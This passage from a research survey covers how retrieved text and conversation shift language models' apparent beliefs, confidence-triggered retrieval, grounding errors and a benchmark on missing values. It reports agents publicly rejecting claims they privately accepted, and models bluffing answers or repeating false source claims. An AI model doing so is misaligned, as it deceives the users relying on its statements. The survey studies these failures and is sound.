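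These changes do not show that the models believed what they read, and the size of the angle does not measure how far they believed it. For a single statement, the true and false replies also differ in whether the model is supporting or refuting it, so the passage may have changed how the model represents the instruction to support or refute. The changes were also not consistently linked to the probabilities the models gave to "True" and "False".

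Even a complete reversal in hidden states can have another explanation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones, then replayed whole conversations to Gemma 3 27B. After a conversation in which the model appeared to praise the power of chakras and call itself a god, the probe ranked wrong answers on that subject above right ones. The probe's readings on basic science stayed roughly the same.

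A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the probe's readings very little. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings moved back and forth with the side the model was playing. The researchers think this fits role-play better than a change of belief. The same caution applies when a probe appears to show a model accepting a retrieved document, even though a document is not a conversation.

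A model might even repeat an error in a retrieved passage because it represents the passage as false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that putting false sentences before a statement lowered the probability of the correct completion. The paper hypothesises that false statements tend to appear together in training text, so a model that recognises one falsehood may predict another.

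Actions can be better evidence of a model's beliefs than answers or probes. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Before and after the reading, they asked the models for their positions on political questions and gave them tasks in which the choice of a tool implied a position. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions and 23.3% of its tool choices, and GPT-5 changed 13.5% and 10.1%. Nobody had asked the models what the text said, so it is harder to explain these changes as the models reporting its contents. The models may still have adopted the text's viewpoint as a role.

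*Beyond Belief* (2026) describes a similar test for factual claims. The model rates how much it trusts a claim, and then a user asks for practical help in a situation where the claim matters. If the model rates the claim as untrustworthy but bases its advice on it, its rating and behaviour suggest different beliefs.

Models can also accept a claim without endorsing it in public. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) studied group discussions in which three agents spread a false claim. After seeing the claim, the other agents endorsed it in 19.7% of their turns but gave the false answer to 51.6% of matched private questions. In 28.6% of the turns with a false private answer, the agent publicly hedged on or rejected the claim. If the private answers reflected beliefs, such an agent made a true statement it believed was false when it publicly rejected the claim.

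### Searching only when confidence is low

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that retrieval is useful when it removes more uncertainty than irrelevant or conflicting passages add. Some systems therefore search only when the model seems unsure. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes signals these systems use, including low token probabilities, disagreement between answers, probes on hidden states and a special marker that the model writes when it needs to search.

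Dong and colleagues used a simple version in which the model first answers without passages and the software averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the average is below a threshold, the software fetches passages and the model answers again.

This method uses an internal signal, the model's confidence, to serve an external target, correct answers. Developers choose the threshold that gives the most correct answers, and users never see the confidence. The signal doesn't need to be calibrated. When Dong and colleagues rescaled it to match how often the model was right, every decision stayed the same because the rescaled signal ranked the questions in the same order. The method can therefore make answers more accurate even if the signal is not the model's real degree of belief.

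The possible gain depends on how often passages help and how often they do harm. Let a be accuracy without retrieval, r the share of questions on which passages correct a wrong answer, and s the share on which they spoil a right one:

- never searching: a
- always searching: a + r − s
- searching only where it helps: a + r

A perfect rule therefore beats the better of the two fixed policies by the smaller of r and s. For Qwen3-8B in the earlier table, the margin is 13.2 points with the Wikipedia index but only 3.7 with the small pools.

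Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 methods using Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows accuracy on four of their six sets of 500 questions. The confidence column uses whichever simple confidence measure did best on each set, so it slightly overstates how well the method works.

| Questions | Never search | Always search | Search when unsure | Searches per question when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
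| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% | 0.28 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% | 0.99 |

The method gained much over always searching only on TriviaQA, where always searching did worse than never searching. On the other three sets, it searched for most questions and gained less than two points. Methods that search repeatedly did better on some questions that combine several facts. On one set of such questions, the best of these methods reached 45.6%, compared with 37.4% for searching once per question, but it needed nearly three searches per question.

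Some of the confidence rule's gain over always searching comes from searching less. Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B answered 68.2% of trivia questions correctly when it never searched and 61.6% when it always read five Wikipedia passages. The confidence rule beat never searching by only one point, so most of its lead over always searching could be achieved without a confidence signal.

They therefore compared the rule with the best policy that ignored the question and had the same limit on passages. When the limit was half a passage per question on average, the rule outperformed that policy in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With higher limits, it did substantially better in only two settings, both using the Wikipedia index. Generating the first answer also takes nearly as long as generating an answer with one passage. At equal speed, the rule did better in only three of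 the seven settings.

The rule is least useful for confident errors. A model that is sure Argentina are still world champions will not search, so it will keep its outdated belief and make an honest mistake. Developers could avoid this by having the model always search on subjects that change often, however confident it is.

### Errors that remain with the source in view

Grounding tests check whether an answer follows from the supplied source. An answer can pass and still be false and dishonest, because it can repeat a claim from the source that is false and that the model does not believe.

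In one task, Sun and colleagues instructed models to answer only from a given passage. Every model did worse when the passage contradicted what the model had learned, and GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with what it had learned. Jeripity Venkata gave five models a similar instruction, and all of them followed a false sentence every time. But those models only had to copy a name from one sentence, while Sun and colleagues' passages often required paraphrase or inference.

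Citations need two checks. Software can easily confirm that a cited document is among those it fetched, which catches invented sources. Checking that the document supports the claim is harder, and a real citation can make an unsupported claim look more trustworthy.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu tested what models do when the source lacks the answer. Their September 2026 benchmark includes 750 questions about invented documents on subjects such as law and medicine. In each document, the researchers replaced the value that answered the question with a "redacted" marker. They also restored the value in 259 of the documents, to check that models declined because the value was missing and not because they refused every question.

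On those 259 documents, the 14 models on average declined or hedged 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and gave the right value 99.2% of the time when it was present. At least one model seems to have done much worse than these averages. Restraint makes up 0.75 of the overall score in this category, and the lowest score was 0.379, so the lowest-scoring model can have declined or hedged on at most about half of the 750 questions (0.379 / 0.75 = 0.51).

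The marker also makes the test easier than ordinary retrieval, because it shows the model where something is missing. A real passage might discuss a drug at length without mentioning the dose, and nothing would flag the gap. Removing the whole sentence instead of marking the gap would be a more realistic test.

Another 750 questions are about people, organisations, places, concepts and works that do not exist. Nova Pro ranked tenth of the 14 models on these but first on missing values. With so few models, the study can't rule out a link between the two abilities. Still, developers shouldn't assume a model that refuses to invent a source will also refuse to invent the contents of a real one.

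Şenol and colleagues' overall measure, which they call "epistemic honesty", penalises any false answer given without a hedge, including an honest mistake, because it does not compare answers with beliefs. The automatic labels also understated the models' caution by about 14 points on a sample of 560 replies that people checked. When a value is missing, though, a firm answer is probably a bluff rather than an honest mistake, because the documents are invented and a model cannot have learned the value elsewhere.
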